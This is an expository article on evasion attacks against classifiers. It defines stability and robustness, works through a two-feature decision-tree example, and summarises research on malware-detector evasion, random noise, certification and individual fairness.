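# Stability and Robustness of Classifiers Under Evasion Attacks

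## Classifiers, evasion attacks and what an attacker can change

An evasion attack is a change to a trained classifier's input, made to cause a wrong prediction. For example, a spammer misspells a word so that a filter lets the message through, or a malware author pads a program with harmless-looking material so that a detector classifies it as ordinary software. A classifier is stable on an input if no change the attacker can make to that input alters the prediction, and robust if it is stable there and the prediction is also correct. Both definitions require specifying which changes the attacker can make.

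### Classifiers and test sets

A classifier is a function, written g, that assigns one class to every input. Each input is called an instance and is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d), one for each of d features. In a loan decision, the features might be income, age and marital status. In a malware detector, a feature might be 1 if the program uses a certain operating system function and 0 if it does not. Each instance also has a true label, y, which is the class it belongs to. The true label of a new instance is normally unknown, and the classifier's output g(x) is an estimate of it.

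A learning algorithm builds g from a training set, a collection of instances with known true labels. Developers then measure g's accuracy on a test set, a separate labelled collection. Accuracy is the share of test instances on which g(x) = y, so a classifier that gets 170 of 200 right has an accuracy of 0.85. The test set is kept separate because a classifier can do well on its training instances by fitting their quirks. The test set should also come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will later receive, since otherwise test accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on those inputs.

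Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, point out that standard learning methods assume training and test data come from the same distribution, and that attackers violate this assumption when they deliberately alter their inputs. Their example is a spam message in which "cheap" is written as "che@p". A filter that is very accurate on ordinary mail may therefore still fail on mail written to evade it.

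### Altering malware to look benign

Windows programs carry a list of the operating-system functions they import, and many malware detectors use that list as their features. An attacker can add entries to it without changing the malicious code. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) collected 3,799 Windows programs, recorded each one as 2,713 yes/no features, and trained a detector that caught 87.5% of the malware in the test set. They then used a second model to choose imports to add to each malicious program, without removing any. Averaged over 20 runs, the detector caught 75% of the malware after 5 additions, 30% after 20 (with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points), and about 5% after 50.

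The effect partly carried over to commercial products. The same researchers rebuilt ten real malware files with 50 extra imports each, using a method designed to keep the original functions working, and submitted them to VirusTotal, which runs a file through about 71 detection engines. On average, 48.7 engines flagged each original file and 22.3 flagged each altered one.

Evasion attacks happen after training is over, whereas poisoning attacks interfere with training itself, for instance by planting bad examples in the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction.

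### The attacker model

Proofs about evasion require a precise statement of which alterations are allowed. This is usually a function A that maps each instance x to the set A(x) of all altered versions the attacker can produce. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) defines an attacker as such a function. For the import attack with 20 additions, A(x) contains every feature list that can be obtained from x by changing at most 20 zeros to ones.

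The original x always belongs to A(x), because the attacker may do nothing. A statement about every member of A(x) therefore also covers the case with no attack. If the attacker cannot change any feature, A(x) is just {x}.

A(x) contains every version of x that an attacker can produce, regardless of how much the attacker knows or how cleverly they choose. In the import experiment, Dautartas and colleagues added 20 imports at random, and the detector still caught 87% of the malware, practically the same share as before. Adding the 20 imports most common in the benign category that the program already resembled reduced this to 69%, and the learned choice reduced it to 30%. All three strategies pick from the same A(x). Testing only against the random attacker would have made the detector look safe, whereas a property that holds for every member of A(x) holds however the attacker chooses. However,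 A(x) can be enormous. If the attacker can flip K yes/no features freely, each instance has 2^K versions, which is more than a billion for K = 30.

### Limits on total change

The most common way to write down A(x) is to choose a distance and a limit k, and to let A(x) contain every z whose distance from x is at most k. Four distances turn up again and again. With two features they are:

- L1, the sum of the changes: |z₁ − x₁| + |z₂ − x₂|.
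- L2, the straight-line distance: √((z₁ − x₁)² + (z₂ − x₂)²).
- L∞, the largest single change: the greater of |z₁ − x₁| and |z₂ − x₂|.
- L0, the number of features that differ, whatever the size of the difference.

Take x = (12,7) and two possible alterations. The first lowers x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 2, and the second leaves x₁ alone and raises x₂ by 3.

| Distance | From (12,7) to (11,5) | From (12,7) to (12,10) |
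|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| L2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 3 |
| L∞ | 2 | 3 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |

An attacker who starts at (12,7) with a limit of 2.5 can therefore reach (11,5) under L2 or L∞ but not under L1, and cannot reach (12,10) under any of the three. Under L0 with a limit of one feature, the attacker can reach (12,10) and even (12,1000), but not (11,5). With a limit of 1, the points the attacker can reach form a diamond under L1, a disc under L2, a square under L∞, and two infinite lines that cross at (12,7) under L0.

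L0 is the natural choice for yes/no features. Zhang and colleagues note that in spam filtering it often equals the number of words the spammer has modified. L2 and L∞ come mostly from work on images, where the attacker wants to keep changes to the pixels too small for people to see.

That reasoning applies poorly to malware and loan applications. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) observe in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the victim of a malware attack never looks at the bytes of the file, so a large change serves the attacker about as well as a small one, provided the program still runs. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, imagine a customer who guesses that a model favours unmarried applicants and lies about her marital status. A distance can compare that lie with a thousand-euro change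 in income, but the result reflects how somebody chose to encode the data and has little to do with how hard it is to lie.

### Budgets and costs

An alternative is to price the changes. In the model of the 2020 paper by Calzavara and colleagues, the attacker has a budget and a list of rules, and each rule names a feature, the values at which the rule applies, the range of the change and the cost. Their worked example has a budget of 10 and two rules:

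- If x₁ lies between 0 and 10, the attacker may lower it by up to 1, at a cost of 5.
- If x₂ lies between 5 and 10, the attacker may raise it by up to 1, at a cost of 4.

The attacker may use the rules in any order and more than once. Starting from (6,8), one use of the first rule gives (5,8) for 5 units. Two uses give (4,8) and use up the budget. One use of each rule gives (5,9) for 9 units. The attacker can't reach (4,9), because that would take two uses of the first rule and one of the second, or 14 units.

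*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version in which the attacker changes each feature at most once. Every feature has a cost and an interval of permitted changes, and the total cost must stay within the budget. Of the four distances, L0 and L∞ fit this scheme. If every feature costs 1 and the intervals are unlimited, a budget of 3 lets the attacker change up to three features by any amount, which is L0 with a limit of 3. If the costs stay at 1 but each interval runs from −δ to +δ and the budget equals the number of features, the scheme is equivalent to L∞ with a limit of δ. L1 and L2 do not fit, because they make a larger change to one feature leave less room for changing the others, and fixed intervals cannot represent that.

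Costs also fit malware in practice better than distances do. Gimenez and colleagues note that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically, which makes that change easy. Removing an import is harder because it requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have.

### Features that cannot change

Some features are outside the attacker's control. The interval scheme assigns such a feature the interval [0,0], which permits no change. For example, a lender that takes repayment history from its own records could treat that feature as fixed while allowing for lies about everything the applicant fills in.

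Gimenez and colleagues argue that an attacker can shift almost any malware feature, at least partly, by adding useless sections or calls to the program. Many features, however, move in only one direction. An attacker without the source code can easily raise the number of imported functions but cannot easily lower it, so the interval of changes for this feature starts at 0. If the attacker can only add strings to a file, the number of readable strings cannot fall, but the share of a given letter among them can, because new strings made of other letters dilute it. Anyone defining A(x) therefore has to check how each feature is computed.

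### Guarantees hold only for the chosen A

Any guarantee about a classifier under attack is specific to a particular A. A proof that covers all of A(x) also covers any weaker attacker, meaning one who can produce only inputs in A(x), but it does not cover an attacker who can make a change outside A(x), however small.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, designed an Android malware detector so that adding features to a program can never lower its malware score. A malicious app that the detector has flagged therefore stays flagged however much harmless code an attacker adds, which makes the guarantee much broader than one with a distance limit. In tests, none of five attack methods got a malicious app past the detector, but all five could only add features. Herzog and colleagues say that removing or obfuscating features is feasible, but they leave both out of scope.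 Hiding a suspicious feature is a change outside A(x), so the proof does not cover it.

Making A(x) very large is sound, but it can make a classifier look less robust than it is. A large A(x) may include feature lists that correspond to no working program, and if a classifier fails only on those lists, its failures don't correspond to attacks that anyone can carry out. Choosing A requires a judgement about what attackers can do in practice, and later mathematical analysis cannot correct a bad choice.

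### A tree with two features

The examples from here on use a decision tree from *Beyond Robustness* that is small enough to check the definitions by hand. A decision tree is a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, that ends in a leaf with a predicted class. This tree has two features, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, +1 and −1. The first test is whether x₁ ≤ 10. If it is, the second test is whether x₂ ≤ 5, and otherwise it is whether x₂ ≤ 8. In both branches, the tree predicts +1 if the second test holds and −1 if it doesn't.

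| | Second test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10 | x₂ ≤ 5 | +1 | −1 |
| x₁ > 10 | x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | −1 |

For the instance (12,7), the first test fails because 12 is greater than 10. The second test is then x₂ ≤ 8, which 7 passes, so the prediction is +1. For (8,6), the first test succeeds and the second test is x₂ ≤ 5, which 6 fails, so the prediction is −1.

With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the tree assigns +1 to the lower part of the plane and −1 to the upper part. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is a single step that runs along x₂ = 5 until x₁ = 10, rises to x₂ = 8, and continues to the right. The threshold at x₁ = 10 separates different classes only where x₂ is above 5 and at most 8. Below that range both sides get +1, and above it both get −1.

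The attacker in this example may change either feature, but not both, by at most 1. In the budget scheme, each feature has a cost of 1 and an interval of [−1, 1], and the budget is 1. Around any instance, A(x) is a cross with arms of length 1. The L1 diamond with a limit of 1 contains this cross, along with points such as (12.5, 7.5) where both features have changed a little. A guarantee against the L1 attacker would therefore also hold against this one, but not necessarily the other way round.

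From (12,7), the attacker can move x₁ to any value between 11 and 13 while x₂ stays at 7, or move x₂ to any value between 6 and 8 while x₁ stays at 12. From (8,6), the attacker can move x₁ to any value between 7 and 9, or x₂ to any value between 5 and 7.

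## Stability, and why a constant classifier always has it

A classifier g is stable on an instance x if

g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x).

A classifier g is stable on x if it gives x the same class as every altered version in A(x), the set of versions the attacker can produce. *Beyond Robustness*, by Calzavara and colleagues, uses this definition. A single z in A(x) with a different prediction shows that g is unstable on x. Showing that g is stable requires ruling out such a z everywhere in A(x).

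Much of the literature on neural networks calls the same property local robustness. For example, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a network as locally robust at x if its output is the same on every input within a set distance of x. The definition does not require the output on x to be correct, so the property is stability.

### Two instances in the example tree

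The attacker in the running example may change x₁ or x₂, but not both, by at most 1. The tree assigns +1 to (12,7). If the attacker changes x₁, x₁ stays between 11 and 13, which is still above 10, so the second test is still x₂ ≤ 8 and 7 passes it. If the attacker changes x₂ instead, x₂ stays between 6 and 8 and still passes. The tree is therefore stable on (12,7).

The tree assigns −1 to (8,6). Changing x₁ alone doesn't affect the prediction, because every value from 7 to 9 leads to the same second test, x₂ ≤ 5, which 6 fails. But the attacker can lower x₂ to 5, which passes the test and changes the prediction to +1, so the tree is unstable on (8,6). The prediction changes only at (8,5) in A(x), and is still −1 at x₂ = 5.001.

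A classifier that is stable on x can be unstable on an altered version of x. For example, the tree is stable on x = (12,7) but unstable on (12,8), which belongs to A(x), because raising x₂ once more gives (12,9), which the tree classifies as −1. An attacker who could make two such moves would therefore succeed from (12,7).

### True labels and stronger attackers

The formula for stability contains g, x and A, but no true label, so anyone who has the classifier and a description of the attacker can check stability on unlabelled inputs. However, a classifier can be stable on an input that it misclassifies. If the true label of (12,7) were −1, the tree would be wrong about it but still stable on it, because no change available to the attacker would alter the tree's prediction.

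A classifier that is stable against one attacker is also stable against every weaker one, so strengthening the attacker can remove stability but never create it. From (8,6), an L1 attacker with a limit of 0.75, which Calzavara and colleagues use in another example, can lower x₂ only to 5.25, so the tree is stable there. Raising the limit to 1 brings (8,5) within reach and removes stability on (8,6), but not on (12,7). Any limit above 1 removes it on (12,7) too. An attacker who can change nothing leaves every classifier stable on every input. A stability rate, the share of test instances on which a classifier is stable, therefore has to come with a description of the attacker.

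### Surviving random noise is not stability

A developer might test for stability by adding random noise to an input many times and checking whether the prediction changes. In the example tree, this test would miss the instability at (8,6), because only one point in A(x) changes the prediction and a random draw from a continuous range has no chance of hitting it. This is partly an artifact of the example, but a similar problem arises more generally when there are many features.

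Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an instance at a straight-line distance ε from a flat decision boundary. They draw random points from a ball of radius δ around the instance, where δ is at least ε, and prove that the probability of drawing a point on the far side of the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2),

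where d is the number of features. If the noise can be twice as large as the smallest successful attack, so that δ = 2ε, the bound is 0.375 for 2 features and about 3 in 10 million for 100 features. For 3,072 features, the number in a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

Random noise has to be much larger than an attack to change a classifier's output, because only movement towards the boundary helps to cross it. An attacker can make a change of size δ entirely in that direction, whereas random noise of the same size spreads over all d directions and typically moves the instance only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. With 3,072 features, noise has to be around 55 times larger than the smallest attack before it typically moves an instance far enough.

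Sutton and colleagues also ran experiments on three image collections: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They trained networks to tell two classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and attacked each image using the network's gradients to find an effective change. For each successfully attacked image, they then tried 2,000 random changes at each of several maximum sizes, measured as multiples of the smallest successful attack they had found. The figures below are medians over several two-class problems, on test images.

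| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Images on which the attack succeeded | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% |
| Of these, images that any random change flipped, up to 2 times the attack's size | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| Up to 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% |
| Up to 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% |

The gap was even wider on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet50, an existing network, was vulnerable to attack on 94.2% of the images, but random changes up to ten times as large as the attack's changed the classification of only 2.5% of those images.

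The flat-boundary theorem explains the direction of these results better than their size. For CIFAR-10, with noise at ten times the attack's size, the theorem limits the chance of success to about one in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should almost never succeed. In the experiment, they succeeded on 41% of the images. The boundaries of real networks are presumably not flat, and the attack may not have found the nearest point on them. Even so, noise at twice the attack's size missed nearly every weakness, so a developer who relied on it would have judged these networks stable.

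Training on noisy images also made little difference to the attacks when Sutton and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, and it reduced accuracy a lot. They describe an exception to the general pattern, in which typical instances lie extremely close to the boundary. Random noise does reveal the problem in that case, but such a classifier would also be very sensitive to ordinary variation in its inputs.

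Statements about random changes can still be useful, provided readers don't mistake them for statements about attackers. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking whether compiler optimisations have altered a neural network's behaviour, bounds the probability of a violation under a distribution that the user specifies. Its documentation states that a positive result does not rule out rare violations or imply worst-case robustness.

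### A constant classifier is stable against every attacker

Let g be a constant classifier, which gives the same class c to every input. For any instance x and any altered version z, g(z) = c = g(x). The proof uses no fact about A, so it holds whether the attacker can change one feature slightly or replace the entire input.

A spam filter that delivers every message is a constant classifier. Spammers can't change its prediction by misspelling words, because the prediction doesn't depend on the message. Calzavara and colleagues mention the constant classifier as evidence that stability does not measure whether a classifier is useful.

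This matters because no useful classifier is stable everywhere against an attacker who can turn any input into any other. Against such an attacker, a classifier that is stable on even one input must give every input the same class. Less obviously, no useful classifier is stable everywhere against an attacker who can make only very small changes, as long as the features are real numbers and the attacker can change all of them.

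### Why other classifiers are unstable somewhere

Suppose that g is not constant, so that there are two inputs a and b with g(a) ≠ g(b). Suppose also that every list of real numbers is a possible input, and that the attacker can move any input by a distance of up to ε, where ε is greater than zero but otherwise as small as one likes. Then g is unstable on some input:

1. Draw a straight line from a to b and call its length D.
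2. Cut the line into n equal steps, choosing n large enough that D/n is smaller than ε.
3. The prediction is g(a) at the start and g(b) at the end, so it changes on at least one step. Call the two ends of that step p and q.
4. The distance from p to q is less than ε, so q is in A(p). Since g(q) ≠ g(p), g is unstable on p.

The proof works for L1, L2 and L∞ alike. In the example tree, a could be (8,6) and b could be (12,7), which are about 4.12 apart in L2 distance. For ε = 1, five steps are enough:

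| Point | (8,6) | (8.8,6.2) | (9.6,6.4) | (10.4,6.6) | (11.2,6.8) | (12,7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The prediction changes between the third and fourth points, so the tree is unstable on both. For ε = 0.01, covering the same line takes 413 steps, and the prediction must still change on one of them.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the same line to prove the slightly stronger result that a single point is unstable for every ε above zero. On the line from (8,6) to (12,7), that point is (10,6.5). The tree classifies it as −1, and any increase in x₁, however small, changes the prediction to +1.

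The paper extends the result to discrete features, such as yes/no features under L0. If the limit is below 1, the attacker cannot change anything, so every classifier is stable. If the limit is 1 or more, a can be turned into b by changing one feature at a time, and one of those changes must alter the prediction.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, had already observed that only the constant classifier has a robustness radius above some minimum everywhere. They define this radius as the distance from an instance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Requiring such a minimum everywhere is an obvious way to define security for a whole classifier.

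### Groups of inputs that an attacker can connect

These proofs assume that the attacker can alter every feature. If the attacker cannot, we can link each input x to every z in A(x) and put two inputs in the same group if a chain of links connects them. A classifier is then stable on every input exactly when it assigns the same class to all inputs in each group.

If the classifier is stable everywhere, the two ends of every link have the same class, and so do all the inputs along any chain. Conversely, if all the inputs in each group have the same class, the classifier is stable everywhere, because every A(x) lies inside the group containing x and so all its members have the class of x.

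A group can be much larger than any A(x). The attacker in the running example can change one feature by at most 1, but a chain of such changes connects any two points in the plane. So the whole plane is one group, and only a constant classifier is stable on all of it.

Suppose instead that the attacker can change x₂ but not x₁. Inputs with different values of x₁ then never belong to the same group, so a classifier that predicts +1 when x₁ > 10 and −1 otherwise is stable everywhere without being constant. Any classifier that uses only features the attacker can't change, such as a lender's own records of repayment history, is also stable everywhere. Its maximum accuracy depends on how well those features predict the true label.

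The links count in both directions even if the attacks go only one way. An attacker who can only add imports to a program cannot turn one with many imports into one with few, but can turn either, in enough steps, into a program with every import on the list. All the feature lists are therefore in one group, and only a constant classifier is stable on all of them. The Android detector by Herzog and colleagues does not have to be constant because its guarantee covers only the apps it flags. Adding features may change a "benign" prediction to "malicious", which makes the detector unstable on some benign apps but does not help a malware author.

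Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues build a defence on these groups in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020). Their classifiers identify who wrote a piece of source code, and the attacker tries to disguise the author by rewriting the code without changing what it does. The attacker may make any number of such changes in any order, such as replacing a for-loop with a while-loop. The defence converts each program into a standard form for its group before classifying it, so every disguised version gets the same prediction as the original. In their experiments, this raised accuracy on attacked programs by up to 70% over undefended models.

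The conversion must keep some programs distinct. If it mapped every program to the same standard form, the classifier would be stable but useless, because it would assign every program the same author. Wang and colleagues also show how a new kind of change can reduce accuracy. If the change connects two groups of programs whose most likely authors differ, a classifier that is stable everywhere must assign both groups the same author and will be wrong more often about one of them.

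When changes are one-way, stability everywhere can be the wrong goal. Suppose an attacker can turn x into z₁ or z₂, which have different true labels and both occur more often than x. A classifier that is stable everywhere must give all three the same class. A classifier that labels z₁ and z₂ correctly would do better, even though it is unstable on x.

### Can stability be certified?

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much more sweeping conclusion from the line argument. Under a definition they quote from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, a classifier is certifiably robust if one can easily guarantee, for any input, that the prediction is constant in some set around it. Since every non-constant classifier on real-valued features has a point where no such guarantee is possible, they conclude that the robustness of non-trivial classifiers cannot be certified. By robustness they mean stability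 in the sense used here.

Their example has one feature and five training instances. The instances at 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and those at 0.7 and 1.0 belong to class 1. A standard machine-learning library fitted a linear classifier that predicts class 1 when

0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0,

which puts the boundary at about 0.6946. The classifier gets all five training instances right. The one closest to the boundary is 0.7, at a distance of about 0.0054, so someone who checked only these five would find the classifier stable for any smaller ε. At the boundary itself it is unstable for every ε above zero. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore regard a certificate based on the five instances as an error.

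They apply the same reasoning to VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, because it tests networks on inputs sampled from existing datasets. They also used a verifier called Marabou to search for any two inputs within ε of each other that a network puts in different classes. For three networks, they found such a pair at each of three values of ε, the smallest 0.001, and no search took more than 51 seconds. Searches on two other networks timed out after an hour. Successful searches were expected, given the theorem, and the searches did not require the inputs to look like anything a camera would record.

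The 2023 preprint calls the usual experimental set-up "invariably misguided" and certification efforts "necessarily futile". The version that Izza and Marques-Silva published in 2025 under the same title calls the set-up "invariably inconclusive" and says certification efforts "can be ineffective". The theorems are the same in both. The 2025 version also keeps the claim that any competition result showing a network to be robust is "necessarily incorrect", which is hard to reconcile with calling the set-up inconclusive.

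That claim does not follow from the theorems. A verifier that certifies the one-feature classifier at x = 0.7 with ε = 0.005 has proved a true statement about the interval from 0.695 to 0.705. The instability at 0.6946 is outside that interval, so it would refute a certificate covering every input but does not refute this one. Izza and Marques-Silva are right that a collection of such certificates is not a guarantee for the whole classifier.

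### All inputs, or the inputs that occur

The usual reply is that security claims concern the inputs a classifier actually receives and the altered versions attackers can make of them. It matters little if a traffic-sign classifier is unstable on coloured static that no camera will produce.

A classifier can be useful and still be stable on every input in such a restricted set. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that if a classifier is stable on two inputs for a distance ε and gives them different classes, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need two classes. Conversely, if instances with different labels in a finite set are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest instance is both correct and stable on the whole set. It is unstable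 only in the gaps between the classes, which may contain few real inputs or none.

In the one-feature example, moving the boundary from 0.6946 to 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, would make the classifier stable on all five training instances for any ε below 0.15, about 28 times the original limit. This is a large improvement if the five instances resemble the inputs the classifier will receive. Requiring stability on every input would hide the improvement, because both classifiers are unstable at their boundaries.

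Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri measure the share of instances, drawn from the same distribution as the data, whose robustness radius is at least r. Leino and colleagues require robustness at every input but let the classifier abstain near the decision boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, require it only for inputs on which the network is confident, and measure confidence as the gap between the two highest class scores. They compute the smallest gap above which a given kind of change never alters the prediction. In one experiment, they blacked out a 3-by-3 square in the middle of images of handwritten digits and found the exact confidence above which this never changed the prediction from "2" to "3". Several of these proposals are called "global robustness", and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*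 (2024) notes that the term has no agreed definition.

Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply, and point out that developers have to infer the distribution of inputs from a tiny part of the feature space and may get it wrong, that a distribution makes some inputs unlikely without excluding them, and that inputs can drift over time. The second point matters especially in security, because a malware author chooses which program to disguise as well as how to disguise it, and can look for one near the decision boundary. An input that was rare in the test set may then become common because the classifier gets it wrong.

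Another difficulty, described in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is that designers care about all the "relevant" inputs, but these have no formal characterisation and a test set usually stands in for them. The reply therefore answers the objection that certification is futile, but the value of a stability rate then depends on how well the test set represents later inputs. Resilience, which also requires stability in a neighbourhood of each test instance, addresses part of that problem.

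### Fairness as stability

In some applications there is no attacker, and stability is the goal. Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, call a classifier fair on a person x if it gives the same output to everyone similar to x. If A(x) is the set of people similar to x, this is the definition of stability, and they use a stability verifier to check fairness.

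They note that fairness in this sense does not depend on whether the classifier's decisions are correct, and that it becomes harder to achieve as more people count as similar. Both facts carry over directly from stability. In their experiments, decision trees trained for fairness as well as accuracy were on average 35% to 45% more fair than ordinary ones and 3.6% less accurate.

Whether a useful classifier can be fair to everybody depends on how similarity is defined. If two loan applicants are similar only when they differ in nothing but sex, each group of applicants linked by similarity is small, and a classifier that ignores sex treats everyone fairly. If applicants are also similar when their incomes differ by up to 100 euros, a chain of small differences connects the poorest applicant to the richest, so a classifier that is fair to every possible applicant cannot use income at all.

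The set of similar people should also contain only people who could exist. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a category with two values, white and black, stored as two yes/no features. Their verifier at first reported unfairness because of an input with "no" for both, which matches nobody under that scheme. They fixed this by requiring exactly one "yes". Izza and Marques-Silva later wrote that, as far as they knew, work on robustness had not taken account of disallowed inputs, but Ranzato and colleagues had done so here.

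A constant classifier also meets the definition of individual fairness. A lender that refuses every applicant gives similar people the same decision, however one defines similarity. Ranzato and colleagues found that some fair models from earlier work were close to constant. Their accuracy was often no better than a constant classifier's, because most people in the datasets had the same label.

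## Robustness: adding a correct prediction

A classifier g is robust on an instance x with true label y if

g is stable on x, and g(x) = y.

Calzavara and colleagues use this definition in *Beyond Robustness* because a constant classifier is always stable, even when its predictions are wrong. Under this definition, a loan classifier that refuses everyone is robust only on the applicants it should refuse. Checking the extra condition requires the true label.

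### An equivalent definition

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, define robustness by a single condition instead:

g(z) = y for every z in A(x).

The two definitions pick out the same instances, as long as x itself is in A(x):

1. Suppose g is stable on x and g(x) = y. For any z in A(x), stability gives g(z) = g(x), so g(z) = y.
2. Suppose instead that g(z) = y for every z in A(x). Since x is in A(x), g(x) = y. Every z in A(x) then has g(z) = y = g(x), so g is stable on x.

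Step 2 fails if the attacker has to change the instance. The example tree assigns +1 to (10.5,6), whose true label is −1. If an attacker must lower x₁ by at least 0.5 and at most 1, every altered version has x₁ between 9.5 and 10 and x₂ = 6. The tree correctly assigns −1 to all of these, so the single condition holds even though the tree misclassifies the original instance. Requiring A(x) to contain x rules out this case.

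Both definitions compare the classifier's prediction on the altered input with the true label of the original input, x. This assumes that the attack doesn't change the true class of x. Some other definitions use a different label.

### Four cases

An instance can be correct or wrong, and stable or unstable, which gives four cases:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Robust: no change open to the attacker causes an error | The attacker can cause an error |
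| Wrong | The error occurs without an attack, and no change removes it | The error occurs without an attack, but some change alters the prediction |

When a classifier is stable but wrong on an instance, the attacker doesn't need to change the instance. For example, if a detector already classifies a piece of malware as harmless, the malware's author can send it out unmodified. A proof of stability for that program would be valid, but it would show that the detector makes the same mistake however the author alters the file.

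Attack experiments can easily omit such mistakes. Herzog and colleagues, whose Android detector no attack got past, count an attack as successful only if it makes the detector accept malware it previously caught. Malware the detector missed from the start counts in other measures, such as the false negative rate. These misses matter for detectors of this type because such detectors can't use signs that an app is harmless as evidence. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier detector with the same kind of guarantee whose detection rate fell by about 13%.

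If an instance is wrong and unstable, a change in its prediction may correct the error. With two classes it always does, because the only other prediction is the right one. With more classes, the change may just replace one wrong answer with another. A correction doesn't help an attacker who wants errors, so this case may seem harmless.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, describe someone who benefits from adding correct predictions. This "false friend" alters the images on which a developer tests a model, so that a bad model passes the test and then fails in use. For example, someone posing as a road cleaner could alter a stop sign on the route where a self-driving car is seeking its permit. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, such changes raised a standard network's accuracy from 94.4% to 100%. They also raised the accuracy of a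 network trained on data with 90% noisy labels to 100%, from only 9.8% on unaltered images.

Robustness counts both stable and unstable errors as failures. This is reasonable if the only concern is attackers who cause errors, but a developer who worries about tampering with the test set also needs to know how stable the errors are.

### Eight instances in the example tree

The tree predicts +1 for x₂ ≤ 5 when x₁ ≤ 10, and for x₂ ≤ 8 when x₁ > 10. It predicts −1 otherwise. As before, the attacker can change either feature, but not both, by at most 1. The test set has four instances with true label +1 and four with −1.

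| Instance | True label | Tests | Prediction | Predictions the attacker can reach | Correct | Stable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12,7) | +1 | x₁ > 10, x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | x₁ from 11 to 13 or x₂ from 6 to 8: only +1 | yes | yes | yes |
| (3,2) | +1 | x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 5 | +1 | x₁ from 2 to 4 or x₂ from 1 to 3: only +1 | yes | yes | yes |
| (14,3) | +1 | x₁ > 10, x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | x₁ from 13 to 15 or x₂ from 2 to 4: only +1 | yes | yes | yes |
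| (5,9) | +1 | x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5 | −1 | x₁ from 4 to 6 or x₂ from 8 to 10: only −1 | no | yes | no |
| (8,6) | −1 | x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5 | −1 | x₂ = 5 gives +1 | yes | no | no |
| (10.5,6) | −1 | x₁ > 10, x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | x₁ from 9.5 to 10 gives −1 | no | no | no |
| (15,12) | −1 | x₁ > 10, x₂ > 8 | −1 | x₁ from 14 to 16 or x₂ from 11 to 13: only −1 | yes | yes | yes |
| (4,12) | −1 | x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5 | −1 | x₁ from 3 to 5 or x₂ from 11 to 13: only −1 | yes | yes | yes |

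The tree's accuracy and stability rate are both 6/8, but the six instances it classifies correctly are not the same six on which it is stable. Its robustness rate is 5/8.

Each of the three failures is a different case. The tree is stable but wrong on (5,9), where the attacker would have to lower x₂ by 4 to change the prediction. It is correct but unstable on (8,6). It is both wrong and unstable on (10.5,6), where lowering x₁ to 10 corrects the error.

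A classifier that always predicts +1 is correct on the first four instances, wrong on the last four and stable on all eight. Its accuracy is therefore 4/8, its stability rate 8/8 and its robustness rate 4/8. A classifier that always predicts −1 has the same three rates. Either constant classifier is stable on two more instances than the tree but robust on one fewer.

### What accuracy and stability imply about robustness

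Write a for the accuracy, s for the stability rate and r for the robustness rate on the same test set, with the same attacker. A robust instance is both correct and stable, so r cannot exceed either a or s. There is also a lower bound. The share of wrong instances is 1 − a and the share of unstable ones is 1 − s, so at most (1 − a) + (1 − s) of the instances can be wrong, unstable or both. The rest are robust, so r is at least 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − s), which is a + s − 1. Together,

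a + s − 1 ≤ r ≤ min(a, s).

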